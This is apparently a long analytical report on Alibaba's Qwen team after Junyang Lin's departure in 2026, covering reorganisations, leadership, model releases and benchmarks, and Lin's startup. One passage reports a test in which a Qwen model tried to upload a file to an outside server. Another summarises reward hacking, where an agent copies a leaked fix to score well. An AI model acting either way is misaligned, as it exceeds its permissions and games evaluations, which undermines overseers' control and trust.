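| Before 3 March | Jingren Zhou (Tongyi Lab) | Junyang Lin |
| Early March | Jingren Zhou (Tongyi Lab) | Jingren Zhou, as acting head |
| 8 April | Jingren Zhou (Tongyi business unit) | No permanent head |
| 8 June | Eddie Wu (Token Foundry) | No permanent head |
| 21 September | Eddie Wu (Token Foundry) | Dayiheng Liu (language models) |

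### Alibaba Token Hub

On 16 March, less than two weeks after Lin resigned, Wu combined five units into a business group called Alibaba Token Hub and took charge of it. As Hall reported in *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group*, the five were Tongyi Lab, the model-as-a-service line (which sells access to models), Qwen (the unit behind the Qwen app), Wukong and AI Innovation. Lin's old team joined the group as part of Tongyi Lab.

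Wu told staff that the group's mission was to "create tokens, deliver tokens, apply tokens". TMTPost's *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* compared the lab to a power plant, the model-service line to the grid, and Wukong and the Qwen app to appliances. If a company uses Wukong to check a contract, one of the lab's models generates the text, the service line delivers it and Wukong presents it in a form the company's lawyers can use.

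The new group at first changed little for the people building models. Jingren Zhou stayed in charge of the lab, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, and Wu was already his boss. But the lab had belonged to Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba said the new group would rank alongside cloud and e-commerce as a core business. The cloud business therefore lost formal control of the model team, though it still owned most of the computers the team needed.

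Token Hub also put the models and the app back under one manager, 15 months after Alibaba had separated their teams. This could have helped or hurt Qwen's researchers, because Wu could now settle disputes over GPUs between research and the app more quickly, in favour of either side. Hall pointed out that fierce competition had cut Chinese token prices to as little as a tenth or a twentieth of American ones. At those prices, a group that depends on token sales has to sell an enormous number of tokens, so its managers have good reason to want models that are cheap to run and popular with paying customers.

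### The April committee

On 8 April Wu turned Tongyi Lab into a business unit and set up a company-wide technology committee, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Jingren Zhou became head of the new unit and the committee's chief AI architect. Feifei Li, a database specialist and not the Stanford AI researcher of the same name, replaced him as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

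Jingren Zhou no longer had to weigh Qwen's needs against those of the cloud business, and he had more time for the models. But he now had to ask Feifei Li, who ran the cloud's AI infrastructure, for GPUs he had previously helped manage.

A business unit usually has its own budget and commercial goals, while a lab may have neither. Alibaba published no targets for this unit, but Wu had recently told investors he expected annual revenue from cloud and AI to pass $100 billion within five years, with paid access to models as the main source of growth. A month earlier, Alibaba had said it never judged the model team on commercial measures. It may have kept to that policy, but the team's work was now much closer to the company's sales plans.

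Yangyuan Chen reports in *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu to Head Firm’s New AI Steering Committee* that the committee's job was to oversee AI strategy and divide computing power and staff across the company. Eddie Wu had promised a very similar role for the Foundation Model Task Force five weeks earlier. All three leaders of the task force (Eddie Wu, Jingren Zhou and Zeming Wu) sat on the committee, and Feifei Li was the only addition among the core members.

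The task force most likely became the committee, although Alibaba doesn't seem to have announced this. Later coverage hardly mentions the task force. In June, *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026) reviewed the year's reorganisations and listed Token Hub and the committee but not the task force. A commentary from the same month mentioned a "three-person group" only when recounting Lin's departure.

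If the committee did replace the task force, Qwen lost a group that existed to support model development. The committee also had to consider cloud customers, shopping and every other part of Alibaba that uses AI.

### Token Foundry

The biggest change for the models came on 8 June, when Alibaba merged the Tongyi unit with Future Life Lab to form Token Foundry, under Wu's direct control. The lab had belonged to the Taobao and Tmall shopping business and made Happy Horse, a video generator, and Happy Oyster, which creates digital worlds that users can explore. Bo Zheng, chief scientist at Taobao and Tmall, oversaw the lab and moved to Token Foundry with these projects.

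Wency Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* that Di Zhang ran the lab under Bo Zheng. Zhang had led the development of Kling, the Chinese company Kuaishou's video generator, and had returned to Alibaba in November 2025. So while Tongyi Lab was building its own video models, called Wan, the shopping business had hired an outside specialist to do similar work.

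Both teams released models in April. Dou reported that Happy Horse quickly reached the top of Artificial Analysis's video ranking that month, when the Tongyi unit also released Wan2.7. DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* suggested that the merger might help the two teams share researchers and computing power, but noted that Alibaba hadn't given this as its reason. The suggestion is sensible because Alibaba had tolerated competition between its model teams, and a team from the shopping business had done at least as well as the official model lab.

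Token Foundry is a division within Token Hub, at the same level as the units for the Qwen app and Wukong, according to 字母榜's *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). Wu therefore heads both Token Hub and the division that builds the models.

In February, if Lin wanted GPUs that Alibaba Cloud planned to rent out, he had to persuade Jingren Zhou, who might then have to persuade Wu. After June, the model division had no separate head, so such requests had a shorter route. But they depend on the attention of Wu, who also runs one of China's largest companies, whereas Jingren Zhou had been able to spend much of his time on models.

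### A promotion or a demotion?

Alibaba made Jingren Zhou its chief scientist on the same day and asked him to set up an AI Future Research Institute for long-term research. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) presented the appointment as recognition of his work on Qwen and noted that chief scientist is the highest academic title in Alibaba's technical ranks.

Others saw a demotion. *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”*, a commentary on TMTPost's Chinese site, argued that he had received a grand title in exchange for his most important team. That seems right as far as Qwen is concerned. In early March he ran Tongyi Lab and the cloud's technology and was acting head of Qwen, but by mid-June he ran none of them.

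A second commentary went too far a day later when it said he had lost all influence. Dou still described him as a member of the April committee, which divides up computing power, and no one reported that he had left it. The new institute could also matter if it gets many researchers and GPUs, but Alibaba gave no figures for either.

### The rumour that Jingren Zhou had resigned

On the evening of 12 June, four days after the appointment, claims that Jingren Zhou had resigned began to spread online. TMTPost carried the story the next morning, citing other reports but no named source, and noted that Alibaba hadn't replied. On 14 June Alibaba told the Chinese technology outlet Bianews that the story was "purely a rumour" and complained that people were organising to spread it.

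The rumour was easy to believe because he had just lost his team and several other leaders of Alibaba's AI work had already left. The second commentary, 钛媒体's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, interpreted the two-day silence as a sign that Alibaba was still negotiating with him, but offered no evidence. One would also expect a large company to reply slowly over a weekend while deciding whether to respond to gossip.

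The denial deserves more weight than the rumour because it concerned one well-known person, whose departure would soon have embarrassed the company if the rumour had been true. The denial doesn't show whether he was happy with the new job or had talked about leaving.

### Dayiheng Liu takes over

Qwen had gone more than six months without a permanent head when the agenda for Alibaba's annual cloud conference listed Liu as leader of the "Qwen LLM" project in Token Foundry. Liang Yang reported the listing on 21 September. Two employees told The Information about the appointment and said it made the team's leadership clearer after the year's repeated reorganisations. There is no doubt that Liu has the job, since he went on stage on 22 September, straight after Wu.

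Liu's career was less international than those of many leading Chinese AI researchers. He took all his degrees at Sichuan University, apart from an exchange in Singapore, and finished his doctorate in 2020. As a student he worked on RikiNet, an entry in a Google contest to answer real search questions by reading whole Wikipedia pages. One part of RikiNet filtered out irrelevant paragraphs, and another predicted the exact answer and used that prediction to help find the paragraph containing it. The system held first place for three months, according to a September article by Zimubang (字母榜).

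Huawei then hired him through its "Genius Youth" programme, where he was one of five people in China to reach the top pay band that year. He left for DAMO Academy in 2021.

Zimubang credits Liu with leading the development of every Qwen language model up to Qwen3.5. That is probably too generous, since Lin was technical lead for most of that time and many others did important work. But Liu had certainly been there throughout. His name is on the main Qwen reports as well as those for vision, sound and image generation, and Zimubang describes him as one of the few people on the team with experience in pre-training, post-training and coding. (This may explain why 36Kr called him the head of reinforcement learning in March while LatePost had him running pre-training.)

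He was also in charge of much of this work well before he had the title, apparently for half a year. The second June commentary described him as running pre-training, post-training and coding. It is a weak source, but it agrees with what LatePost reported about March and what Zimubang wrote in September.

Lin had also been Qwen's public face, while Liu had rarely appeared in public. Zimubang thought Liu's steadiness suited a team that needed reliable delivery after the upheaval. A less famous technical head might also suit Alibaba, although nobody has reported that this influenced the choice.

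### The rumour about Hao Zhou

On 27 November a Chinese social media account claimed that Hao Zhou, the former Google DeepMind researcher who leads Qwen's post-training, had left. Qwen denied it the same day and said it would sue. In its statement, quoted in full in 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026), Qwen said that the account had invented the story and even got his name wrong, and that false claims about the team kept appearing.

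The account mistakenly wrote his given name as 浩 instead of 昊. Both characters are pronounced "Hao". Yicai repeated this part of the denial too. The mistake is poor evidence that the story was false, because other people made it when writing about real events. For instance, the second June commentary used the wrong character in its account of his arrival at Alibaba.

The speed and firmness of the denial are better evidence. Alibaba took about two days to answer the rumour about Jingren Zhou, and TechNode reported that in the November case Qwen replied within the day and threatened legal action over a named employee. If Alibaba had known he was leaving, it would have been more likely to say nothing. As of early December there was no sign of a newer change, so Liu and Hao Zhou were apparently still in their jobs.

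### What happened to the plan to split the team?

Alibaba hasn't published an organization chart for Token Foundry, so the best clues to its structure are the jobs people hold. The first June commentary described the March plan as if it had gone ahead, with an "assembly line" replacing Lin's self-contained team. But its description of the plan came from LatePost's March reporting, and it gave no details of an actual split.

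The known details of Liu's job suggest that Alibaba didn't fully carry out the plan, at least for language models. The plan was meant to make pre-training and post-training separate teams under the head of the lab. Instead, Liu oversaw both from March onwards, and Alibaba eventually made him head of Qwen's language models. Hao Zhou leads post-training, but that stage already had its own leader under Lin, Bowen Yu. Hao Zhou answered to Jingren Zhou in March and probably answers to Liu now, though no one has reported this.

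It is less clear what happened to Qwen's work on images, speech and infrastructure. Liu's title mentions only language models, but in September he also presented Qwen's image and speech models and plans for video. He may run all of that work, or he may have been speaking for colleagues elsewhere in Token Foundry. Alibaba may also have combined the developers of Qwen-Image and Wan while keeping both names. It is also unclear whether Qwen still has the infrastructure group that Lin built or again relies on Alibaba Cloud's.

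"Rebuilt" therefore describes the team better than "split" or "kept whole". The language team seems to have stayed together, or come back together, inside a larger division that also includes Alibaba's video and world models. This doesn't necessarily mean that management came to agree with Lin. With Lin, Yu and Hui gone, Alibaba had few people who could run even one of the main stages of training, and Liu already knew all of them.

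## Did Qwen's models and open releases suffer?

Qwen's best models kept improving after March 2026 and stayed competitive with those of other Chinese labs on independent tests. Alibaba kept releasing open models, including, in August, the first from its top "Max" line. But it released fewer open models than in the year before, kept most of its flagships closed, and by early December had apparently not replaced the small models it released on 2 March.

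### What Alibaba released

Releases are hard to count because one model can appear several times. Previews of Qwen3.7-Max were on a public leaderboard on 14 May, six days before the official launch, according to Digital Applied (2026). The table below counts each model once, at its launch, and leaves out compressed copies. It lists the release of the weights separately.

Most of the dates for open models come from Qwen's GitHub page. The hosted models began with Qwen3.6-Plus, according to Treasury Today's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.6 Plus to accelerate agentic AI deployment for enterprises* (2026), and noze's *Qwen3.6* also mentions a preview of a Max model. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit in Hangzhou, and Quartz reported the launch of Qwen3.8-Max. NewMaxx's link post *Alibaba’s Qwen-3.8-Max-0902 Debuts With The Weirdest Flex Ever* (2026) dates an update of that model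 to 2 September. The dates for the Qwen4 models come from Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Parameters (total / active) | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | – | Closed | – |
| April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | – | Closed | – |
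| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion / 3 billion | At launch | Apache 2.0 |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | At launch | – |
| 20 May | Qwen3.7-Max | – | Closed | – |
| July | Qwen-Image-3.0 | – | Not at launch | – |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | After 9 days, text only | Custom |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | At launch | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | – | Apparently closed | – |
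| By October | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | – | Open | – |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | Closed | – |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion / 3 billion | At launch | Apache 2.0 |

A dash means the weights are closed or the detail is unconfirmed. It is unclear whether Alibaba later released the weights of Qwen-Image-3.0. The table is probably incomplete, since Alibaba also sells variants such as Qwen3.8 Max Prime and Qwen3.8 Omni Flash (*Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

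### Did the pace slow?

Alibaba launched new flagships faster after Lin left. It launched three in the year before his departure (Qwen3, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5) and four in the nine months after (Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max). Fortune (2026) quoted Mehul Gupta, a data scientist at DBS Bank, who thought the team's speed was "starting to look ridiculous".

Fortune also contrasted the two months between Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8 with the year between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. That comparison is unfair to Moonshot, which released Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 in between.

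Open releases slowed. In the year before the departures, Qwen released 17 general-purpose open models: eight sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and eight sizes of Qwen3.5. This excludes improved versions of existing models, such as the July 2025 update to the largest Qwen3 model (covered by VentureBeat). By the same rule, the table has six open models in nine months, or about eight a year.

Alibaba's own totals also suggest that releases slowed. The company had released over 200 models by late April 2025 and over 400 by early March 2026, an average of about 20 a month. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports a total of over 460 by mid-August, or about 11 a month since early March. The totals are rounded, but only a large rounding error could account for a drop of that size.

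Some of the decline is less of a loss than it looks, because Qwen no longer needs a separate set of models for images. In September 2025 it released separate open models for images and video (Qwen3-VL) and for speech (Qwen3-Omni), as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes. Two months later Qwen3-VL came in sizes from 2 to 235 billion parameters, according to Tongyi Lab (2025). Since Qwen3.5, the main open models have mostly handled images themselves.

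On the GitHub release list, the longest break in the main open series since March lasted 112 days, from 22 April to 12 August, because Alibaba released no weights for Qwen3.7. There was a longer gap of 158 days between Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, when Lin was in charge.

### How good were the new models?

Artificial Analysis is the best independent source because it has tested Qwen and its rivals throughout the year. But it often changes the tests in its Intelligence Index. The same model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored 46 in August and 29 on a later version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max*. Scores in the table below can therefore be compared only within a row or between the last two rows, which use the same version.

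| 2026 | Qwen | Kimi | DeepSeek | US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Not among the top three open models | K2.6: 54 | V4 Pro: 52 | GPT-5.5: 60 |
| Early August | Qwen3.8 Max: 56 | K3: 57 | – | Claude Opus 4.8: about 56 |
| Mid-August | Qwen3.8 27B: 52 | – | V4 Pro 0813: 53 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 52 |
| Late October | Qwen3.8 Max (0902): 34 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | V4.1 Flash: 32 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
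| Mid-November | Qwen4-Max: 43 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | – | Leaders: 60–65 |

Qwen wasn't leading when Lin left. In January, its best closed model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, trailed most of its peers on agentic tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The Qwen3.5 flagship ranked third among open models in February, according to *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B Achieves #3 Position in Open Weights Model Rankings*.

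By the end of April, three other Chinese models held the top places among open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek had released them the week before, and each had at least a trillion parameters. They would probably have overtaken the much smaller Qwen3.5 flagship no matter who was running Qwen.

Qwen3.8 Max closed most of the gap in August. It was one point behind Kimi K3 and level with Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. However, on a test of office work, it took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for Qwen3.7 Max, and processed 15 times as many input tokens because the test resends the whole conversation at every step.

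*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the model's score as 58, not 56, and ranks it fifth in the world. The index probably changed slightly in the meantime, since GLM-5.2 also rose two points.

Qwen4-Max scored 43 on an index in November, three points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026). 一水 (2026) reported in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* that it scored nine points above the September update of Qwen3.8 Max and cost about 67% less to run on the same tests. Both Qwen models have 2.4 trillion parameters, so the gain came from better design and training rather than a bigger model. Qwen4-Max also ranked sixth for building web pages on Code Arena.

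The leading Western models were still well ahead, at 60 to 65 points according to Schock's *Qwen4-Max* (2026), a weaker source. Most of Qwen's apparent fall since August, when it looked level with the American models, may come from a change in the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 5 of the index in October, the gap between the best open model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. The new version relies more on private tests, where Chinese models have tended to do worse, so the August scores probably overstated how close Qwen was.

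### Alibaba's own scores

Alibaba's figures suggest that the team concentrated on coding and agents. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6, according to Qwen's model card. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose only from 41.4 to 43.6. Managers had reportedly been unhappy with Qwen's coding before Lin left, so one would expect the new leadership to focus on it.

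Alibaba reported DeepSWE scores of 75.7 for Qwen4-Max and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Stan reported that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. The Terminal-Bench scores are a reason to doubt that Qwen had caught up in coding generally, despite its narrow lead on DeepSWE.

### How open was Qwen after the pledge?

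Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B within six weeks of Eddie Wu's 5 March open-source pledge. According to Alibaba Cloud, anyone could download the weights before the model was fully available on Alibaba's paid service.

Alibaba was already keeping its biggest models closed under Lin. When it launched Qwen3 in April 2025, all the models were open, as Fortune (2025) reported. That September it kept Qwen3-Max closed, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes closed weights as normal for top-tier Qwen models since late 2025. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were both closed, although The Next Web's summary of its Qwen4-Max story contrasts that closed model with "earlier Qwen flagships".

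Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. Few people have the hardware to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, but universities, cloud companies and large businesses could now study or host it themselves. Users couldn't turn off the open version's reasoning, and it accepted only text, while the hosted version also accepted images.

Qwen3.8-Max also had a stricter licence than Qwen's smaller models. According to eWeek, a company that sells access to models or an AI assistant for work needs separate permission from Alibaba if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. A bank with revenue above that threshold could still run the model for its own staff without permission.

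These terms make it harder for competing cloud companies to win customers with Alibaba's own model. The licence exempts internal use and some single-purpose tools, so eWeek went too far in arguing that it makes any truly successful enterprise pay eventually.

Three weeks after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba updated the hosted version but apparently did not release the new weights. The update scores 34 on Artificial Analysis' index, which would have put it first among open-weight models in the firm's October ranking, where the best scored 32.

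Then Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. Its reasons may have been commercial, but may also have included safety. In October the AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve hacking skills and added training to reduce risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such protections are easier to maintain on a hosted model, because people who have a model's weights can remove the protections with further training.

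Alibaba promised smaller open models with the same design, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026). The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, arrived 18 days later. Alibaba says the model beat a popular model from the previous generation on 10 of 12 main tests and that a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (凤凰网, 2026).

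### What happened to the small models?

Developers had worried most about models small enough for a laptop or phone. Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a good laptop, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August and ranked first among 135 models in its class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it was one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters and called it "truly astonishing". In March he had hoped that Qwen3.5 wouldn't be the team's last release.

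Like the small Qwen3.5 models, the model still used too many tokens. It generated 160 million to complete the index, while the median for its class was 43 million. This makes it slow on a laptop.

Qwen released much less for phones and cheap computers. As of mid-August, its GitHub list contained no successor to the 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B models, and 凤凰网 described the 35-billion-parameter model as the first small or medium-sized Qwen4. Running that model requires enough memory for all 35 billion parameters. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion, probably because that count includes a large lookup table that the figure in the model's name excludes.

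The smallest sizes had apparently gone nine months without a replacement. That doesn't yet prove Alibaba has abandoned them, because the small Qwen3.5 models came about ten months after the small Qwen3 ones. If Alibaba hasn't released any Qwen4 models under 10 billion parameters by mid-2027, the fears of March 2026 will look much more justified.

### How the March forecasts turned out

The investor quoted by 36Kr had predicted that Qwen would be delayed by at least six months to a year if the group left. That would have put Qwen roughly 13 to 19 months behind American labs, so in August its models would have matched American models from July 2025 or earlier.

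Qwen did much better than that. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis still listed Claude Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's leading model, so Opus 4.8 was probably little more than three months old when Qwen3.8 Max matched it. Private tests would probably show a longer lag, but they are unlikely to add ten months. The forecast runs until March 2027, and its condition was arguably never met, but so far there is no sign of the delay it predicted.

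Recode China AI was right that Alibaba wouldn't switch to closed models immediately. Its prediction that Alibaba would "almost certainly" invest less in open source is harder to judge. Alibaba released fewer open models, and the largest had a stricter licence than Apache 2.0, but it was also far bigger than any open model Alibaba released under Lin. Total downloads passed 3 billion by August, up from 1 billion in January, although the later figure also includes ModelScope.

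The newsletter also predicted that other Chinese labs would follow Alibaba, but that DeepSeek would limit any retreat from open releases. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, but Alibaba hadn't closed Qwen4-Max by then, so Moonshot can't have been copying that decision. In early December DeepSeek set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model, according to a TechNode headline. If DeepSeek becomes more cautious, it will do less to limit a retreat than the newsletter predicted.

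### Why the record can't isolate Lin's absence

Lin's team had almost certainly started on the Qwen3.6 models that came out in April. Even Qwen3.8-Max is based largely on work done under him, because it is essentially a much larger version of the Qwen3.5 flagship, with the same mix of attention layers and the same number of experts.

Qwen4 is the first series since March with a substantially new architecture. It keeps the linear attention but replaces full attention with a method that skips parts of the text. If someone asks about the cancellation terms in a thousand-page contract, the model can focus on the relevant passages instead of comparing each new token with the entire document. Qwen4-Max also has 328 billion parameters that work like a cache. According to Deutscher, they store the results of common calculations so the model doesn't have to repeat them.

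Qwen4-Max is therefore the best test of the team without Lin, and it did well. It launched more than eight months after he left, so most of its training probably happened after his departure. But Alibaba hasn't said when training began, and some of the research behind the design may predate his exit.

Alibaba's spending and organisation changed at the same time. It reorganised its AI units three times in the spring and put the model division directly under Wu. Its revenue from AI products reached 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). That revenue gave the company more reason to pay for large training runs. In November Alibaba said it was training the next Qwen on chips it had designed itself.

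If losing Lin delayed the team by four months, but extra GPUs and quicker decisions saved four months, the release dates would be the same as if neither had happened. Lin might also have chosen a different set of models, with more sizes for phones and fewer hosted flagships, and no benchmark could show whether that would have been better.

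## Where did the people who left go?

Junyang Lin founded a company in Shanghai, Binyuan Hui went to Meta and Bowen Yu went to ByteDance. Kaixin Li's next job is unclear. On 26 March, before announcing the company, Lin posted an essay on X, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, explaining where he thought AI was going.

### From reasoning to acting

The essay starts with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early models that reason at length before they answer. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt. In mathematics, code and logic, a program can check whether an answer is right. These checks give more reliable scores than human preferences do, so the model learns to give correct answers rather than merely plausible ones.

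Training these models also took a lot of engineering, because developers had to generate huge numbers of attempts, check them quickly and keep the model stable as it changed. Lin saw this as a shift from scaling pre-training to scaling post-training.

He expected the next shift to be towards "agentic thinking", meaning thinking in order to act. A model solving a mathematics problem has all the information at the start and can think for as long as needed. An agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, which tool to use, and how to change its plan after a failure.

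Lin argued that developers should train the model and its environment as one system, including the "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools and memory. If an agent is booking a trip and the cheap train sells out while it compares hotels, its next step should depend on what the booking site now shows. No fixed set of training texts can contain the site's response to everything the agent might try, so the agent needs a real or simulated site to practise on. Lin thought developers should now care as much about good environments as they once did about varied data.

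Lin considered the hardest problem to be "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug may find the later repair in the project's history and copy it. Training then rewards the agent for finding leaked answers. Better tools make an agent more useful but also give it more ways to cheat, so Lin expected designing environments and scoring programs to become a serious bottleneck.

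Agents also make it harder to keep GPUs busy. If a model takes one minute to write some code and the tests take three, a GPU that waits for the results works only a quarter of the time. If the system rotates among four attempts, the GPU can write one while ordinary processors test the other three. Lin wanted developers to separate the machines that generate attempts from those that update the model, so that neither has to wait for the other. One drawback, which he didn't discuss, is that the model may have changed by the time slow tests finish, so it learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

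He also expected systems to get more of their ability from organising several agents. One agent would plan the work, specialists would handle different subjects, and others would do narrow tasks and keep the details out of the planner's memory.

TMTPost thought the essay's ideas weren't especially new, and that readers were mostly curious about how Lin saw the field. That seems fair, since Lin noted that the Qwen3 launch post had already announced a move from training models to training agents, and he praised Anthropic for fitting its models' reasoning to practical work such as coding.

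### Second thoughts about Qwen3

The essay's most specific criticism of Qwen is about the attempt to combine quick answers and long reasoning in one model. In early 2025, many people on the team wanted a model that would automatically adjust the amount of reasoning to suit each question. Qwen3 was a step towards this, but Lin wrote that "we did not get everything right" in balancing the merger of the two modes with the quality and variety of the post-training data.

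Lin blamed the difficulty mainly on the data, because the two kinds of answer require opposite habits. A shop that wants to label a million reviews as positive or negative needs one word for each. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, the output becomes about 500 times as long. On a hard proof, the model might need those extra tokens. Lin thought carelessly mixed training data produced a model that was mediocre at both, with rambling reasoning and quick answers that were less reliable and too expensive.

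Many business customers still wanted cheap, predictable answers for bulk work, so later in 2025 Qwen released separate versions for quick answers and for reasoning. Lin still thought the ideal was a single model with a smooth range of effort, and Anthropic, Zhipu and DeepSeek had all released combined models.

He also warned that very long reasoning can be a sign that a model is failing to prioritize. He didn't mention Qwen3.5 here, but the criticism fits its small models, which produced extremely long answers.

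### Pragmatik Labs

Lin announced his company, Pragmatik Labs, on 12 August. Its main operating business in China, Yuyong (Shanghai) Technology, dates from 13 May, according to company records cited in China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

The name comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects meaning. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but the speaker usually wants the window open. An agent must also use context to work out what a user wants from a short instruction. Lin wrote that he had studied linguistics because a friend recommended pragmatics to him, and that the name "just means being back to where it happens", as Dina quotes him. The name also refers to pragmatism, which he thought should guide the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. The Chinese name, Yuyong,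 comes from the word for pragmatics, and the 7 in the short form "p7k" stands for the seven letters between the P and the K.

The company's website describes two kinds of agent, according to 凤凰网's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026). Digital agents would do office work and run business processes, while physical agents would carry out long tasks in real surroundings. The company also says it will turn research into products, learn from how they perform, and explore systems beyond current methods. It was already advertising for staff who wanted to build "superintelligence" of lasting value to people.

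Lin had been interested in both kinds of agent at Alibaba, where he set up a robotics team. But building both is ambitious for a new company. A software agent that makes a mistake can often start again with little lost, while a robot may break something. *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026), a commentary by a 凤凰网 user, suggests that the company could first teach agents to plan and recover from errors on computers, then transfer those skills to robots. This is the author's guess, and skill at using a web browser may not help much with picking up a cup.

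Even the digital half was difficult. According to the same commentary, Lin contributed to OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 long computer tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In August the best model completed about a fifth of them, though newer models probably do better.

At launch, Pragmatik had not shown a model, demonstrated a product or given a release schedule. Reports of its second funding round in November, such as TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), said it was developing agents but didn't name a product. The August descriptions of its website don't mention open models, which many of Lin's admirers abroad probably wanted most.

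### Who invested?

The first reports of fundraising appeared on 13 May, the day the company registered. They said Lin was seeking a $2 billion valuation and that the venture capital firms Gaorong and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) were in talks to invest, according to DoNews. In June The Information reported that the round was complete. Bloomberg reported the second round on 20 November.

| | First round | Second round |
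|---|---|---|
| Reported valuation | About $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Reported amount | At least $220 million | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Investors | Gaorong, HSG, Tencent, Shanghai Future Industries Fund | HyT Capital, CDH Investments, the carmaker Geely |
| Company's response | Lin named the investors but gave no amounts | No reply to questions |

Two unnamed sources told The Information that Gaorong and HSG each invested about $100 million and Tencent about $20 million. 每日经济新闻's *前阿里千问技术负责人林俊旸创办AI公司，估值20亿美元，腾讯跟投* (2026) also attributes the $2 billion valuation to someone familiar with the deal, who may be one of those two sources. In its report on the November round, 凤凰网科技 said neither Pragmatik nor its new investors had answered requests for comment.

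The Shanghai government finances the fourth investor in the first round. Its fund started with 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) and later grew to 15 billion, according to 投资界. The fund runs for 15 years, which suits slow work such as robotics better than a shorter term would.

Nobody has reported how much the state fund invested, but the ownership records allow a rough estimate. Lin and entities he controls held 88% of the operating company in August, and outside investors held 12%. At a valuation of $2 billion, 12% is worth $240 million. The three known investments total $220 million, so the state fund may have put in about $20 million. This assumes that everyone paid the same price and that the records cover the whole deal.

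Pragmatik's $240 million is a small budget for an AI company. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, it would rent about 13,700 GPUs for a year, with nothing left for salaries or robots. Alibaba pledged more than $53 billion for infrastructure and AI, over 200 times as much. Lin complained in January that Chinese labs lacked compute for research, and his own company almost certainly has much less than Alibaba. But Pragmatik doesn't have millions of chatbot users to serve, so it can devote a larger share of its compute to research. Shanghai also gives AI companies a total of 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for computing power, models and data, though it isn't clear whether Pragmatik receives any.

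### Hui at Meta and Yu at ByteDance

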